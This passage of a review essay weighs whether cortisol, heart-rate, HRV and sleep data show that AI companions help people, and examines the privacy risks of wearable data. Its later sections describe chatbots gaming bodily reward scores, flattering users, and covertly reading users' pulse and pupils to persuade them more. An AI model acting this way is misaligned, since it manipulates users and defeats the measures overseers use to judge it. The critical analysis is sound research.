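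Cortisol therefore agreed with people's answers, which is some evidence in favour of bodily measures. The researchers had expected the opposite result, so wishful analysis is unlikely to explain it. The combined difference held after they adjusted for influences such as age, smoking and caffeine. But when they compared the groups one by one, only the avatar differed significantly from the doctor in person, and that difference did not hold after the adjustment. They also chose not to correct for the number of tests across the study.

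A human was behind every consultation, so the ability of an AI doesn't explain the difference. Speech doesn't explain it either, because the avatar and the doctors all spoke, and cortisol fell fastest with the avatar. Mayer and colleagues suggest that people felt less judged when they thought no human was watching them. This is consistent with the large cortisol response to a hostile panel in the Trier Social Stress Test.

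Disbelief could also explain much of why people were less stressed with the avatar than with the doctor, but little of the difference between the chatbot and the doctor. Among people who saw the doctor in person, each extra point of credibility was associated with 0.52 more points of stress. The avatar was 16 points less credible than the doctor, which would predict about 8.3 points less stress, most of the actual gap of 10.3 points. The chatbot was only 3 points less credible, which would predict 1.5 points less stress, but the actual gap was 12.2. This calculation is rough because the link between credibility and stress was weaker in the avatar group, and feeling stressed may itself make a situation seem more credible.

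People who used the chatbot, which produced the lowest stress ratings, got 86% of the multiple-choice questions right, significantly fewer than those who had a video doctor or an avatar. The difference from the in-person doctor was not significant. All four groups did about equally well on free-recall questions. The chatbot group's weaker recognition may be due to the difference between reading a text and listening to a speaker. A clinic that chose between these formats by cortisol or stress ratings would have missed this weaker recognition.

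The experiment ran from May to October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, when few people had held a fluent conversation with a machine. Participants were mostly young women, and 35 of the 163 were men. A patient with a real diagnosis may react quite differently to hearing it from software.

Researchers can separate the effect of an AI from the effect of its label by giving different partners the same label. The *Review Reports* on a trial by Huang, Wu and Yang describe such a design. For four weeks, young adults with anxiety received online therapy from an AI, online therapy from humans presented as AI, or nothing. The outcomes included anxiety and sleep quality, but the reviewer's summary mentions no sleep tracker. With one, the trial could have tested whether an AI and a person affect sleep differently when users believe both are machines.

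### Falling cortisol and painful heat

Cortisol can fall after an unpleasant experience. In *The Potential of a Robot Presence in Close Relationship*, researchers applied painful heat to volunteers and took blood before and after. Cortisol was 0.72 standard deviations lower after the pain, probably because the volunteers were most tense while waiting for it. If they had talked to a chatbot instead, the same fall would have looked like evidence that the chatbot soothed them.

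The volunteers then talked with someone through a robot and went through the pain again with the robot present. Oxytocin, the hormone from the trust experiments, was 0.49 standard deviations higher after this second round than after the first. Because the round with the robot came second, the comparison can't separate the effect of the robot's company from that of getting used to the procedure.

Research on care robots has produced a far larger cortisol result. *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* pools six randomised trials of robots for stress and pain, with 504 participants. In one of them, by Rossi and colleagues, children going through a medical procedure with NAO, a small humanoid robot, showed a fall in salivary cortisol with an effect size of 2.36. That is about twice the difference between the hostile and friendly panels in the experiment by Richer and colleagues. It would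 be surprising if a robot affected the body twice as much as a panel's hostility does, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

Results from the other pooled trials vary widely. Skin conductance favoured PARO, a robotic seal for older adults, and another robot moderately reduced children's distress while a nurse inserted a drip. But healthy children who went through a social stressor lost more of their good mood when they had a robot with them (−0.52), and one trial in older adults found no difference. The average effect was 0.53, with a confidence interval from −0.48 to 1.53. The review's prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably fall, runs from −1.57 to 2.62, which covers large harm to very large benefit.

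Part of this spread comes from what the trials measured. The pool combines cortisol, skin conductance, observers' ratings and children's own reports as if they all measured the same thing. These measures agree only loosely, so their average doesn't correspond to any particular state. Pooling the cortisol results separately would be better, but there are too few trials for that to add much.

### Slower hearts during and after chats

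Heart rate is the easiest of these signals to record accurately. Three recent studies found that it was lower when people used an AI or a robot, but each result has an obvious alternative explanation.

MEM-STRESS, the stress-support chatbot that reads data from an Oura ring, had an estimated advantage of 2.3 points on the 40-point Perceived Stress Scale over the chatbot without ring data. This difference could be chance, since the confidence interval ran from a 4.8-point advantage to a 0.1-point disadvantage. The ring group also began the study with slightly higher stress (23.9 against 22.4), and people who start high tend to move back towards the average.

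Shimgekar and colleagues then looked at heart rate in the ring group. It averaged 80.7 beats a minute in the hour before chats, 76.4 during them and 80.4 in the hour after. They rightly decline to attribute this difference of about four beats to the chatbot.

The main reason is movement. People generally sit down to type, but in the hour before and the hour after they may climb stairs or walk to a bus stop. Suppose someone's heart rate is 76 when sitting and 100 when walking. An hour with ten minutes of walking has an average of:

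(50 × 76 + 10 × 100) / 60 = 80

Ten minutes of walking would therefore produce the whole difference, even if the chat had no effect on the heart. The quick return to 80 afterwards also fits this explanation, because people get up when they finish.

The heart-rate averages come from different sets of chats. The team had readings during 107 chats, but had readings from the hours before and after for 290. The ring normally takes a reading every five minutes, so it may have recorded nothing during a short chat. If the 107 chats came disproportionately from people with slow pulses, that alone would lower the average during chats. The comparison group wore no rings, so nobody knows whether using an ordinary chatbot or doing a crossword would have coincided with the same four-beat difference.

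Over the four weeks, daily heart rate also fell slightly (a correlation of −0.07 with time). After the first sessions, the ring recorded more minutes of both "high stress" and "high recovery". Both increases are hard to explain together as effects of the chatbot. Shimgekar and colleagues suspect that the ring was still calibrating to each wearer's normal levels.

People in both groups reported more pleasant feelings and less tension after a chat than before it. Pleasantness rose by about half a point on a nine-point scale with the ring data and by 0.8 points without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The calmer mood is consistent with the lower pulse, but both would also be expected if people had simply sat down and written about their day.

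A fairer test would compare the ring's readings during the chat with those from the last few minutes when the same person was sitting still beforehand. Researchers could use the ring's movement data to find those minutes. They could also give rings to both groups, and to a third group that spends the same time on something dull.

In *Do LLMs Outperform Human Agents in Anxiety Symptom Alleviation?*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoided some of this by making participants anxious first. An AI or an untrained person then tried to help them by talking or telling jokes, while sensors recorded the participants' pulse and sweat. With the AI, heart rate fell by more than ten beats a minute, and sweat responses fell by four to six a minute. Results with the human helpers varied more.

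Heart rate drops by itself once a stressful event is over, often within five minutes, so the fall of ten beats may not be due to the AI. If someone's pulse is 90 at the end of a frightening task and would have reached 78 after five minutes alone, a fall of 12 beats with an AI is no evidence that the AI helped. Without a group that simply waited, the study can't show that the AI calmed anyone. The abstract mentions no such group and doesn't give the number of participants.

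It can still show that people recovered faster with an AI than with an untrained person, provided that the two groups were otherwise alike. That would be consistent with Mayer and colleagues' result. Faster recovery could mean that the AI helped, or that an awkward stranger slowed recovery, since telling jokes to an anxious person is difficult and most people have no practice at it. Speaking also raises heart rate, so if participants typed to the AI and spoke to the humans, their hearts would have beaten faster with the humans regardless of which helped more.

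Wang and colleagues recorded four signals and identified heart rate and sweat responses as the most reliable. If they chose these two for showing the clearest changes during the experiment, that choice partly explains the size of the reported changes.

*Tactile regulation with pocket-sized robots* has a better comparison than either of these studies. Children spent two minutes holding a small robot that responded to touch, and they also held the same device while it was passive. Both conditions therefore involved sitting, holding something and taking part in an experiment. Among the 18 children in the main comparison, heart rate was 3.4 beats a minute lower with the active robot (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 6.1).

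The effect is small next to the differences between children (d = 0.32), and two minutes is a very short time. The paper's comparison to what people achieve with daily meditation is generous. The children also moved less with the active robot, which would lower their heart rate whether or not they felt calmer. A child who sits still may be benefit enough for a parent in a waiting room, but as evidence about feelings, the lower heart rate has the same weakness as the four beats in MEM-STRESS.

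### Nobody has followed companion users' bodies for months

As of late 2026, no published trial seems to have followed users of AI companions for months while measuring their cortisol, HRV or sleep. People use companions for months or years, and the most serious hopes and worries about them are about long-term effects. For example, a companion might improve someone's sleep by giving them company in the evening, or worsen it by keeping them up.

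The closest studies were shorter or tested something else. MEM-STRESS lasted four weeks and offered support for stress rather than companionship. Shimgekar and colleagues mention an eight-week study of HealthGuru, a chatbot that uses smart ring data to coach people on sleep, but the study had only 16 participants.

Longer trials have relied on self-reports. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that distressed university students who used a conversational AI for 12 weeks ended up with lower anxiety scores than students in face-to-face group therapy. In *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots*, caregivers confided in a robot over ten sessions. They reported less stress at the fifth session than at the start, but no further drop by the tenth. The researchers recommend adding physiological measures in longer studies.

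*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, the trial closest to ordinary companion use, lasted three weeks. People who chatted with Replika for at least ten minutes on most days ended up no less lonely than people who played word games, and the two groups' relationships and social health did not differ significantly either. The Replika users did report a stronger desire to connect with others after one week (1.95 against 1.46) and after two (1.94 against 1.49).

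That desire could mean that the chatbot had encouraged people to seek company, or that it had left them wanting something it couldn't give. Researchers couldn't tell which from cortisol, but they probably could from a record of whom people met. Sleep data could show whether the evening chats made people sleep less.

It would not be difficult to add bodily measures to a 12-week trial. Participants could wear a sensor ring at night and give a three-centimetre hair sample at the end, which would cover roughly the whole period. A sample taken before the trial would provide a baseline. The main expense would be recruiting enough people to detect a small effect.

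The table lists the studies that took physiological measurements while people talked with an AI or a robot, or with something they believed was one.

| Study | Measure | Bodily result | Self-report result | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proctor and colleagues, 297 people | HRV | Fell with both human and chatbot | Human conversation reduced loneliness more | Talking alone could lower HRV |
| Mayer and colleagues, 163 people | Salivary cortisol | Fell in all groups, somewhat faster with the "AI" | Less stress with the "AI" (52.1 against 63.5) | Role play, with a human operating the "AI" |
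| Shimgekar and colleagues, 60 people, 30 with rings | Heart rate | About 4 beats a minute lower during chats | No significant difference in stress between groups | Not randomised, and no adjustment for movement |
| Wang and colleagues, number not in the abstract | Heart rate and skin conductance | Fell more consistently with AI than with untrained people | None in the abstract | No mention of a group that simply waited |
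| Yamamoto and colleagues, 35 people | Heart rate and its spread | No significant difference between robot and human | Most found the robot friendly, and some felt uneasy | Too small to detect anything but a large effect |
| *Empathetic Conversational Agents* | HRV and skin conductance | HRV differed, and sweat responses were larger with the empathetic character | Some felt nervous with the empathetic character | Arousal could come from empathy or from nerves |

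## Whether a calmer body means a person was helped

Suppose a sensor measured heart rate without error, and a good randomised trial showed that chatting with an AI companion slowed people's evening heart rate by four beats a minute. That result would matter only if the slower heart rate led to something people want, such as sleeping better or getting on with their families. Medical researchers have often faced the same question about their own quick measures, and some of those measures improved while patients got worse.

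### When a quick measure can replace a slow one

A trial of a blood pressure drug can measure blood pressure after two months, but it might need years to count strokes. Blood pressure is a surrogate outcome here, a quick measure that stands in for the slower one that matters. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) reports that between 17% and 78% of trials use a surrogate as a main outcome, depending on the field and the definition.

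Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict condition for this. The surrogate has to capture the treatment's whole effect on the true outcome. Once we know a person's surrogate readings, knowing which treatment they received should tell us nothing more about how they will fare:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

*Informed decision‐making*, a review of these methods, explains that the surrogate also has to predict the outcome. Any effect on the surrogate has to change the average outcome.

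A surrogate must do more than correlate with the outcome, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 lonely people do puzzles every evening for six months while 100 others talk to an AI companion. A perfect sensor sorts them into calm and tense, and researchers count how many see friends every week.

| | Puzzles | Companion, if calm has its usual meaning | Companion, if it replaces company |
|---|---|---|---|
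| Calm people who see friends | 24 of 40 (60%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| Tense people who see friends | 24 of 60 (40%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Everyone who sees friends | 48 of 100 | 56 of 100 | 38 of 100 |

In the last column, calm people still see friends more often than tense people do, and the companion has doubled the number of calm people. Yet ten fewer people see friends in the companion group than in the puzzle group. Prentice's condition fails because calm people who used the companion have a 40% chance of seeing friends, compared with 60% for calm people in the puzzle group.

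Manyara and colleagues consider Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited practical use. Researchers now look for evidence that people with better surrogate readings have better outcomes, and that treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. Blood pressure has both kinds of support. In a meta-analysis of 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants, larger falls in blood pressure brought proportionally larger falls in strokes, heart failure and deaths. The evidence for many other surrogates is weaker. In one review of cancer trials, about half of the correlations between a treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on survival were 0.7 or less.

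### The drugs that corrected the heartbeat

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. People with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether drugs that suppress these beats would save lives. According to Veeva's trial registry page, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, 27 centres began randomising patients in June 1987 and planned to include 4,400.

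The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) describes an unusual first step, in which patients tried up to three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) before randomisation while a portable monitor recorded their heartbeat. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 people had entered this phase, and a drug had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (75%). Only those people went on to receive an active drug or a placebo, so one of these drugs had already suppressed the extra beats of everyone in the active group.

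In April 1989 the investigators stopped encainide and flecainide, because 56 of 730 patients taking them had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The final report on the two drugs, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), breaks down the deaths by cause:

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
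| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

Over an average of ten months, 8.3% of patients died on the drugs and 3.5% on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Milder problems, such as fainting and non-fatal heart attacks, were equally common in both groups, so tracking them would not have revealed the danger. The investigators continued testing moricizine until August 1991, when they stopped it too because of excess deaths.

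The extra beats did predict death, and the drugs did suppress them. A trial that measured only heart-monitor readings would have reported a 75% success rate. The drugs must have caused harm in some other way, which the final report could not identify.

The arrhythmia trial shows that a treatment can kill people even when there is good reason to expect a benefit, the monitor is accurate and the improvement it records is real. Chatbots differ from heart drugs, and the success of blood pressure as a surrogate shows that such reversals aren't inevitable.

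### Raising HRV without protecting the heart

Researchers have also found that heart rate variability (HRV) doesn't always reflect the health of the heart. Scopolamine is a drug often worn as a skin patch for travel sickness. In *Effects of low dose transdermal scopolamine on heart rate variability*, 61 men who had recently had a heart attack wore either a scopolamine patch or a dummy patch for a day. The drug raised several measures of HRV by 26% to 35%. Since high HRV goes with better survival after a heart attack, the drug looked promising.

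*Do increases in markers of vagal activity imply protection from sudden death?* (Hull, Vanoli and colleagues, 1995) tested that question in dogs that had survived a heart attack. The researchers chose seven that had gone into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic and often fatal heart rhythm, when they exercised with restricted blood flow to the heart. The drug scopolamine raised the dogs' heart rate variability by 41% and slowed their resting heart rate by 14%. A wearable would have scored them as very relaxed, but six of the seven went into ventricular fibrillation again when they repeated the exercise test.

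Vanoli (1998), in *Autonomic control of heart rate*, contrasts this with exercise training, which raised HRV in the same kind of experiment and strongly protected the heart. The drug also raised HRV but gave very little protection. Seven dogs are a small sample, but the comparison shows why we can't judge a rise in HRV on a wearable without knowing what caused it. If the rise came from a conversation with an AI, we would need separate evidence that it reflected a benefit.

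### Useful arousal

Exercise lowers heart rate variability (HRV) at first and raises it only with training. In *Vascular and autonomic recovery after resistance training*, the standard deviation of the intervals between heartbeats fell from 55 to 30 milliseconds right after a session and was back to about 53 half an hour later. In *Running in the heat reduces time to task failure*, runners' HRV stayed low for up to an hour and recovered by the next day. Amekran and El hangouche (2024), in *Effects of Exercise Training on Heart Rate Variability in Healthy Adults*, pooled trials with 623 people and found that training raised RMSSD, a measure of HRV, by 0.84 standard deviations.

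Exposure therapy, in which patients face what they fear without their usual means of escape, is a closer parallel to a conversation. Kellner, Santai Mareljic and Yassouridis (2026), in *Is Morning Exposure Therapy More Successful?*, call it the gold standard for anxiety disorders. Their patients spent 90 minutes with something they expected to cause them distress of at least 70 out of 100. Two people withdrew before the first session because they dreaded it. Patients were less distressed in the second session than in the first, but anyone who judged the treatment only by the first session would have stopped it.

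The body's arousal during therapy isn't a reliable sign of success either. In *Timing matters*, Meuret, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016) treated 24 people with panic disorder and agoraphobia and found that those with higher cortisol before a session improved more by the next one. But Kellner and colleagues describe a later meta-analysis that found no significant link between cortisol and the results of exposure therapy, and later work on social anxiety in which higher cortisol went with worse results. In Stone's *How anxious is too anxious?*, young people with high bodily arousal responded less well to brief therapy.

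Experiments that change cortisol are better evidence than these correlations. *Glucocorticoid-induced enhancement of extinction* describes small randomised trials in which patients took cortisol an hour before exposure therapy for a fear of spiders or heights. A month later they were less afraid than the comparison group. A researcher who treated high cortisol as a sign of harm would have preferred the less effective treatment.

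### Misleading calm

Sedatives can make people feel better while hindering their recovery. In *Acute and delayed effects of alprazolam on flight phobics during exposure*, Wilhelm and Roth (1997) sent 28 women with a fear of flying on two flights a week apart. Before the first flight, half took the sedative alprazolam and half took a placebo.

| | Alprazolam group | Placebo group |
|---|---|---|
| Reported anxiety, first flight | 5.0 | 7.4 |
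| Heart rate, first flight | 114 | 105 |
| Reported anxiety, second flight | 8.5 | 5.6 |

The sedated women had a better first flight but a much worse second one. The number who had panic attacks rose from one of 14 to ten. The placebo group's first flight was hard, but their second was easier, which is how exposure is supposed to work.

This result supports the use of bodily measures. On the first flight, people who took the sedative reported less anxiety than those on placebo but had higher heart rates, and heart rate was the better guide to what happened later. But with scopolamine the heart readings were misleading, so neither kind of measure can be trusted on its own during treatment. The researchers discovered the harm in this study because they put everyone on a second flight.

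People can also stay calm by avoiding a difficult conversation. In *Daily interpersonal coping strategies*, 1,512 adults described their day by phone on eight consecutive days and gave saliva samples on four of them. They felt worse on days when they argued with someone than on days when they avoided an argument. But the day after avoiding one, they felt worse and had more physical symptoms and higher cortisol than after a day without any tension.

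This doesn't show that arguing would have been better, because the next-day comparison was with days that had no tension, and people may avoid the arguments that matter most. *Daily Dyadic Coping Predicts Changes in Marital Adjustment Among Couples in Stepfamilies* (Stephenson, Herriot and DeLongis) provides some longer-term evidence in the same direction. It followed 67 couples for two years and found poorer marital adjustment among wives who tended to withdraw from daily family stress. The withdrawal could be a cause of the poorer adjustment or a result of it.

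### Soothing evenings with a companion

Suppose a woman who has quarrelled with her sister tells an AI companion about it every evening. The companion is kind, and her pulse slows. Because she no longer feels bad at bedtime, she keeps putting off calling her sister. She also talks to her friends less often. A perfect sensor would correctly record that she calmed down on a hundred evenings, but it would not record the lost contact. That loss might affect her sleep or cortisol after a year, or it might never affect either.

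Calming down first may instead allow her to ring her sister without shouting. The evening readings would look the same either way, so researchers would have to find out whether she rang.

Giving a chatbot bodily data may shift its advice slightly toward the body. MEM-STRESS, the ring-linked stress chatbot, was not trained to slow users' pulses, but it ranks patterns in the ring data and attaches hints to them, such as offering "a body-calming step" when heart or breathing patterns suggest activation. Shimgekar and colleagues report that 14.5% of the coping skills it suggested were related to the body, compared with 5.7% for the chatbot without ring data.

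### Evidence that would connect tonight's pulse to next year

To validate a bodily measure as a surrogate for the benefit of AI companions, researchers would need many randomised trials of different companions. Each trial would measure the effect on the body in the first week and the effect on sleep, relationships or daily functioning six months later. If researchers plotted one effect against the other, with one dot per trial, the dots should lie close to a line that also predicts the results of new trials. The graph would also show what Manyara and colleagues call the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the body that reliably predicts a real benefit.

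A handful of trials wouldn't be enough. With 178 people per group, as in the model trial of a companion app, each estimated effect has a standard error of about 0.11. If the true effects of different companions vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, more than half of the variation between the dots is noise. Even a perfect surrogate would show a correlation of only about 0.47, assuming the errors in the two measures are unrelated. Statisticians can correct for the noise, but they need many trials to do it well.

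Published trials of AI companions don't yet seem to provide any data on whether a calmer body means a person was helped. The nearest evidence comes from psychotherapy. In *Heart Rate Variability Predicts Therapy Outcome in Anxiety Disorders*, 40 people with social anxiety had one long exposure session, and those with higher resting HRV beforehand had fewer symptoms a month later. *Why Does Psychotherapy Work and for Whom?* reports that depressed patients with higher cortisol before therapy tended to be more depressed after it, in six studies with 495 patients. It found no overall link across five studies of anxiety disorders.

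These readings were taken before treatment, so they may help predict who will do well. But changing them through treatment might not help people, just as changing a predictive reading with the heart drugs did not help patients. Sleep needs less evidence because a lasting increase in sleep is itself a benefit.

### Training a system on the body

Problems with a surrogate get worse when developers use it to train a system. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and gradually shifts towards actions with higher rewards. If a slower pulse brings a higher reward, the program will shift towards whatever slows the pulse.

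Suppose developers try 1,000 styles of conversation and keep the one that lowers heart rate most. If a style's effect on heart rate has a correlation of 0.1 with its benefit to people, the chosen style will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average at lowering heart rate but only about 0.3 above average at helping. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the weak positive link still holds among the most extreme styles. If those styles lower heart rate by keeping people away from every upsetting subject, the chosen one could do harm.

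Most of the measures in earlier sections have a cheap route to a better score:

| Score | How a chatbot could improve it without helping |
|---|---|
| Heart rate | Get the user to lie down before each chat |
| HRV | Pace the user's breathing in every conversation |
| Skin conductance | Stick to dull subjects |
| Cortisol | Move chats to the evening, when levels are lower anyway |
| Sleep from a tracker | Persuade the user to lie still in bed, since trackers count much of that as sleep |

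Developers wouldn't need to intend any of this. It would be enough that the training process came across these tactics and that they worked.

McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, built a system of this kind for a simulated car. Four people each drove through a virtual maze for about 20 minutes with a pulse sensor on one finger. When people are frightened, less blood reaches their fingers and the pulse wave narrows. The researchers trained a neural network to predict this narrowing from the view through the windscreen. They then trained a driving program on a mixture of two rewards:

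total reward = λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × predicted calm

The task reward was for speed, distance or reaching a goal. With λ at 1, the program learned from this reward alone, and with λ at 0, it learned only from the predicted pulse. Mixtures worked best. With λ at 0.25, the program learned faster and crashed less during training than with the task reward alone. It also did better than a program whose second reward was for keeping away from walls. So the drivers' pulses contained useful information about danger, often before a collision.

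When the predicted pulse dominated the reward, however, the car barely moved, because staying nearly still was a safe way to keep an imaginary driver calm. The task reward prevented this in the mixed version, because McDuff and Kapoor could easily measure speed and distance. Developers of an AI companion have no comparable measure of whether a user's life is going better, which is why they might turn to the pulse in the first place. A companion rewarded mainly for keeping the user's pulse calm could end up making pleasant conversation about nothing.

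More recent projects use brain signals. An electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording from electrodes on the scalp, shows a characteristic response when a person sees something go wrong. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this response is attractive because people produce it involuntarily and without interrupting what they are doing. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) used decoders built from the recordings of 12 people to reward a robot program. For nearly all 12 people, the program learned faster than one that received only occasional task rewards, even when the decoder was only moderately accurate. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) notes that many earlier systems needed recalibration for each user.

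These results are encouraging for robots, but they don't carry over easily to AI companions. The brain response, unlike a slow pulse, reflects a person's judgement that a particular movement was a mistake, and the researchers could check it against whether the robot did its task. None of these projects trained a chatbot. The chatbot in *Sensed but Not Told* followed written instructions to adapt its replies to heart rate and pupil size, and wasn't trained to improve a bodily score.

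### Ratings can be gamed too

Defenders of rewards based on bodily measures can reply that the alternatives are no safer. A chatbot trained on ratings can learn to flatter, and people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated flattering answers higher. A chatbot trained on time spent can learn to make conversations hard to leave. Users can't change their cortisol levels out of politeness, and a companion chatbot that kept them talking until two in the morning would score lower on sleep even if they gave it five stars.

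The argument about sleep is good. The argument about flattery is weaker than it looks, because cortisol responds most clearly to the threat of being judged, and a flatterer removes that threat. Mayer and colleagues suggest that people were less stressed with a supposed AI doctor for much the same reason. A bodily score might therefore favour flattery just as ratings do. Researchers could test this by repeating the conversations about real conflicts in Cheng and colleagues' study while taking heart and saliva measurements. If flattered participants were calmer as well as less willing to apologise, a reward based on those measurements would not protect against flattery.

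Ratings also let people take the purpose of a conversation into account, which a pulse reading can't do. A user can say "I hated that conversation, but I needed it", and developers can ask again a month later, after the call to the sister, in case the user has changed their mind. People may still answer badly, as the women on the first flight did.

The case for using bodily data is strongest when developers keep them out of the reward and use them as a check. If a companion trained on ratings shortens its users' sleep, the sleep data reveal a problem that the ratings missed. Once developers add sleep to the reward, training can favour behaviour that raises the tracker's score without improving sleep, so a good score becomes weaker evidence. Developers would then need another check not used in training, such as how often users see their friends.

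## Privacy costs and the risk of manipulation

A company that wants to use sleep to judge whether its companion chatbot helps users must first collect their sleep data. Heart, sleep and movement records can reveal a good deal unrelated to whether a chatbot helped, and a chatbot that can read them may use them to influence the person wearing the sensor. These are drawbacks of a physiological measure even when it is accurate.

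### What the records reveal

Apple has shown how much a model can infer from ordinary watch data. In *Beyond Sensor Data*, Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025) trained a model on records from about 162,000 volunteers in a heart study. Each input was a week of hourly summaries of 27 measures, such as steps, heart rate, walking speed and wrist temperature, rather than the raw signals.

Given one week from a pregnancy and one from outside a pregnancy, the model scored the pregnant week higher about 86% of the time. Adding the pulse signal from the wrist raised this to 92%. The figure for respiratory infections was 76% with both kinds of data. The model also detected which medicines people took, including beta-blockers and antidepressants.

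A figure of 92% doesn't mean that 92% of the model's guesses would be right. Suppose its scores follow bell curves, 2% of users are pregnant, and a company accepts false alarms for 5% of those who aren't. Among 10,000 users, the model would flag about 128 of the 200 who are pregnant and 490 of the 9,800 who aren't, so only 21% of the flags would be correct. An advertiser might still find the flags useful, because a flagged user is ten times as likely to be pregnant as a user picked at random. A woman whose employer saw the flag could be harmed whether it was right or wrong.

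Data from wearables can also reveal drug use. Bae, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Interpretable, Transparent, and Unobtrusive Detection of Acute Marijuana Intoxication*, combined Fitbit and phone data from 33 young adults who used marijuana at least twice a week. Their program detected when people were high with 99% accuracy, but people were sober in about 96% of the five-minute stretches the researchers had labelled, so a program that always answered "sober" would have been 96% accurate. The researchers also divided the stretches at random between training and testing, so the program had probably been trained on other parts of the same smoking sessions it was tested on. Still, smoking marijuana does raise the resting heart rate within minutes, and *Monitoring Substance Use with Fitbit Biosignals* lists earlier work that used wearable sensors to detect cocaine and other drugs.

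### Recognising people without their names

Researchers usually remove names before they share such data. Chikwetu, Miao and colleagues (2023), in *Does deidentification of data from wearable devices give us a false sense*, of security?, reviewed 72 studies that tried to recognise people from wearable signals alone. They typically succeeded 86% to 100% of the time, and some needed only a second or two of recording. The preprint of the review, *Does de-identification of data from wearable Biometric Monitoring Technologies*, describes several of them:

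| Signal | People | Recording needed | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats, from a sensor in clothing | 33 | 10 heartbeats | 96% |
| Brain waves, from one electrode | 46 | 2 seconds | 95% |
| Wrist movement while walking | 30 | 10 seconds | 100% |
| Movement while typing | 34 | 30 seconds | 99% |
| Wrist movement while brushing teeth | 51 | 50 seconds | 96% |

The row on typing matters most here because chatbot users type. *Sharing digital health data responsibly* (Nebeker, Samiei and Kumar, 2026) also describes WristPrint, a study that identified people with 96% accuracy from one day of raw wrist movement data.

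These groups are small, and picking one person out of 34 is much easier than picking one out of a million. Only four of the 72 studies had more than 100 participants (206 to 421), though their results were similar. To put a name to a recording, an attacker must also match it to a second set of data in which the names are still attached.

In *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing*, Wang, Khatibi and colleagues (2025) tested a more realistic attack, in which the attacker doesn't know whether the person is in the database. Using ECGs from 109 people, their program matched people with 85% accuracy. It missed 12.8% of the people who were in the database and wrongly matched 15.6% of those who weren't.

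That second error rate would produce many false matches in a large database. Suppose an attacker has named recordings of 100 people and searches 10,000 anonymous recordings that include all of them. At those rates, the program would correctly match about 87 of the 100 people, but it would also accept 1,544 of the 9,900 other recordings. At most about 5% of its matches could be right.

An attacker who can narrow the search is more likely to identify the right person. If an employer knows that a member of staff joined a sleep trial, and only five participants fit her age, sex and town, the program would on average wrongly match her to fewer than one of the other four.

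Real attacks might be less or more successful than this. Wang and colleagues drew the attacker's recordings and the target recordings from the same public datasets, while a real attacker would probably have a recording from another day and another device. Most of the people also came from collections of heart patients, whose heartbeats may be unusually distinctive. But in Help Net Security's *Your heartbeat could reveal your identity, even in anonymized datasets*, Wang reports similar success with the optical pulse signal that most watches use, so the problem isn't limited to ECGs.

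### Joining the body to the chat log

A smart ring record that nobody could trace on its own becomes easy to trace when it is stored in the same account as the wearer's chat logs. People tell an AI companion where they work, what their sister is called and which doctor they see on Thursday.

Physiological data and chat logs also reveal more together than either does alone. From sleep data, an outsider could tell that a woman began sleeping badly in March, and her chat log could show that her husband moved out that week. Physiological data can also reveal what a user has kept out of the chat. For example, a man may tell his AI companion that he has stopped drinking while his overnight heart data suggest that he hasn't.

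The ring-linked chatbot MEM-STRESS used such a joint record. Shimgekar and colleagues stored roughly 160 ring measurements per person per day, or about 4,500 over the four weeks. The chatbot received short statements about how the previous day differed from the person's normal, but did not read the stored measurements directly. It also received a summary of earlier chats that covered recurring sources of stress, emotional ups and downs, and ways of coping. A language model used the statements and summary to write a cautious description of the person's recent state.

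That description is new sensitive information that neither the ring nor the user supplied. It may also be a wrong guess about the user's state of mind, and if it leaked, a reader would have no easy way to tell.

### A chatbot that secretly reads the body

In *Sensed but Not Told*, 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset with a built-in pulse sensor and eye cameras. Each person picked four topics they had a clear opinion on, from a list covering AI ethics, education, the cost of living and social media. They then argued aloud about each topic for six to eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which took the opposite side.

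In two of the four conversations, the researchers gave the model figures on how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during each turn, plus resting averages. They instructed it to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone, and not mention the signals. In the other two, the model got neither the data nor these instructions. Participants had one conversation of each kind before learning about the sensing and one of each kind afterwards.

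| | With body data | Without body data |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness before disclosure, from 1 to 7 | 3.75 | 2.33 |
| Opinion moved towards the chatbot, all conversations | 25 of 47 (53%) | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Opinion moved away from the chatbot, all conversations | 6 of 47 | 6 of 46 |
| Replies containing a question mark | 68% | 92% |

Before participants knew about the sensing, the data made the chatbot seem 1.42 points more persuasive (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). Once they knew, the advantage shrank to 0.33 points, which could be due to chance. Across conversations before and after disclosure, opinions shifted an average of 0.57 points further towards the chatbot when it had the data.

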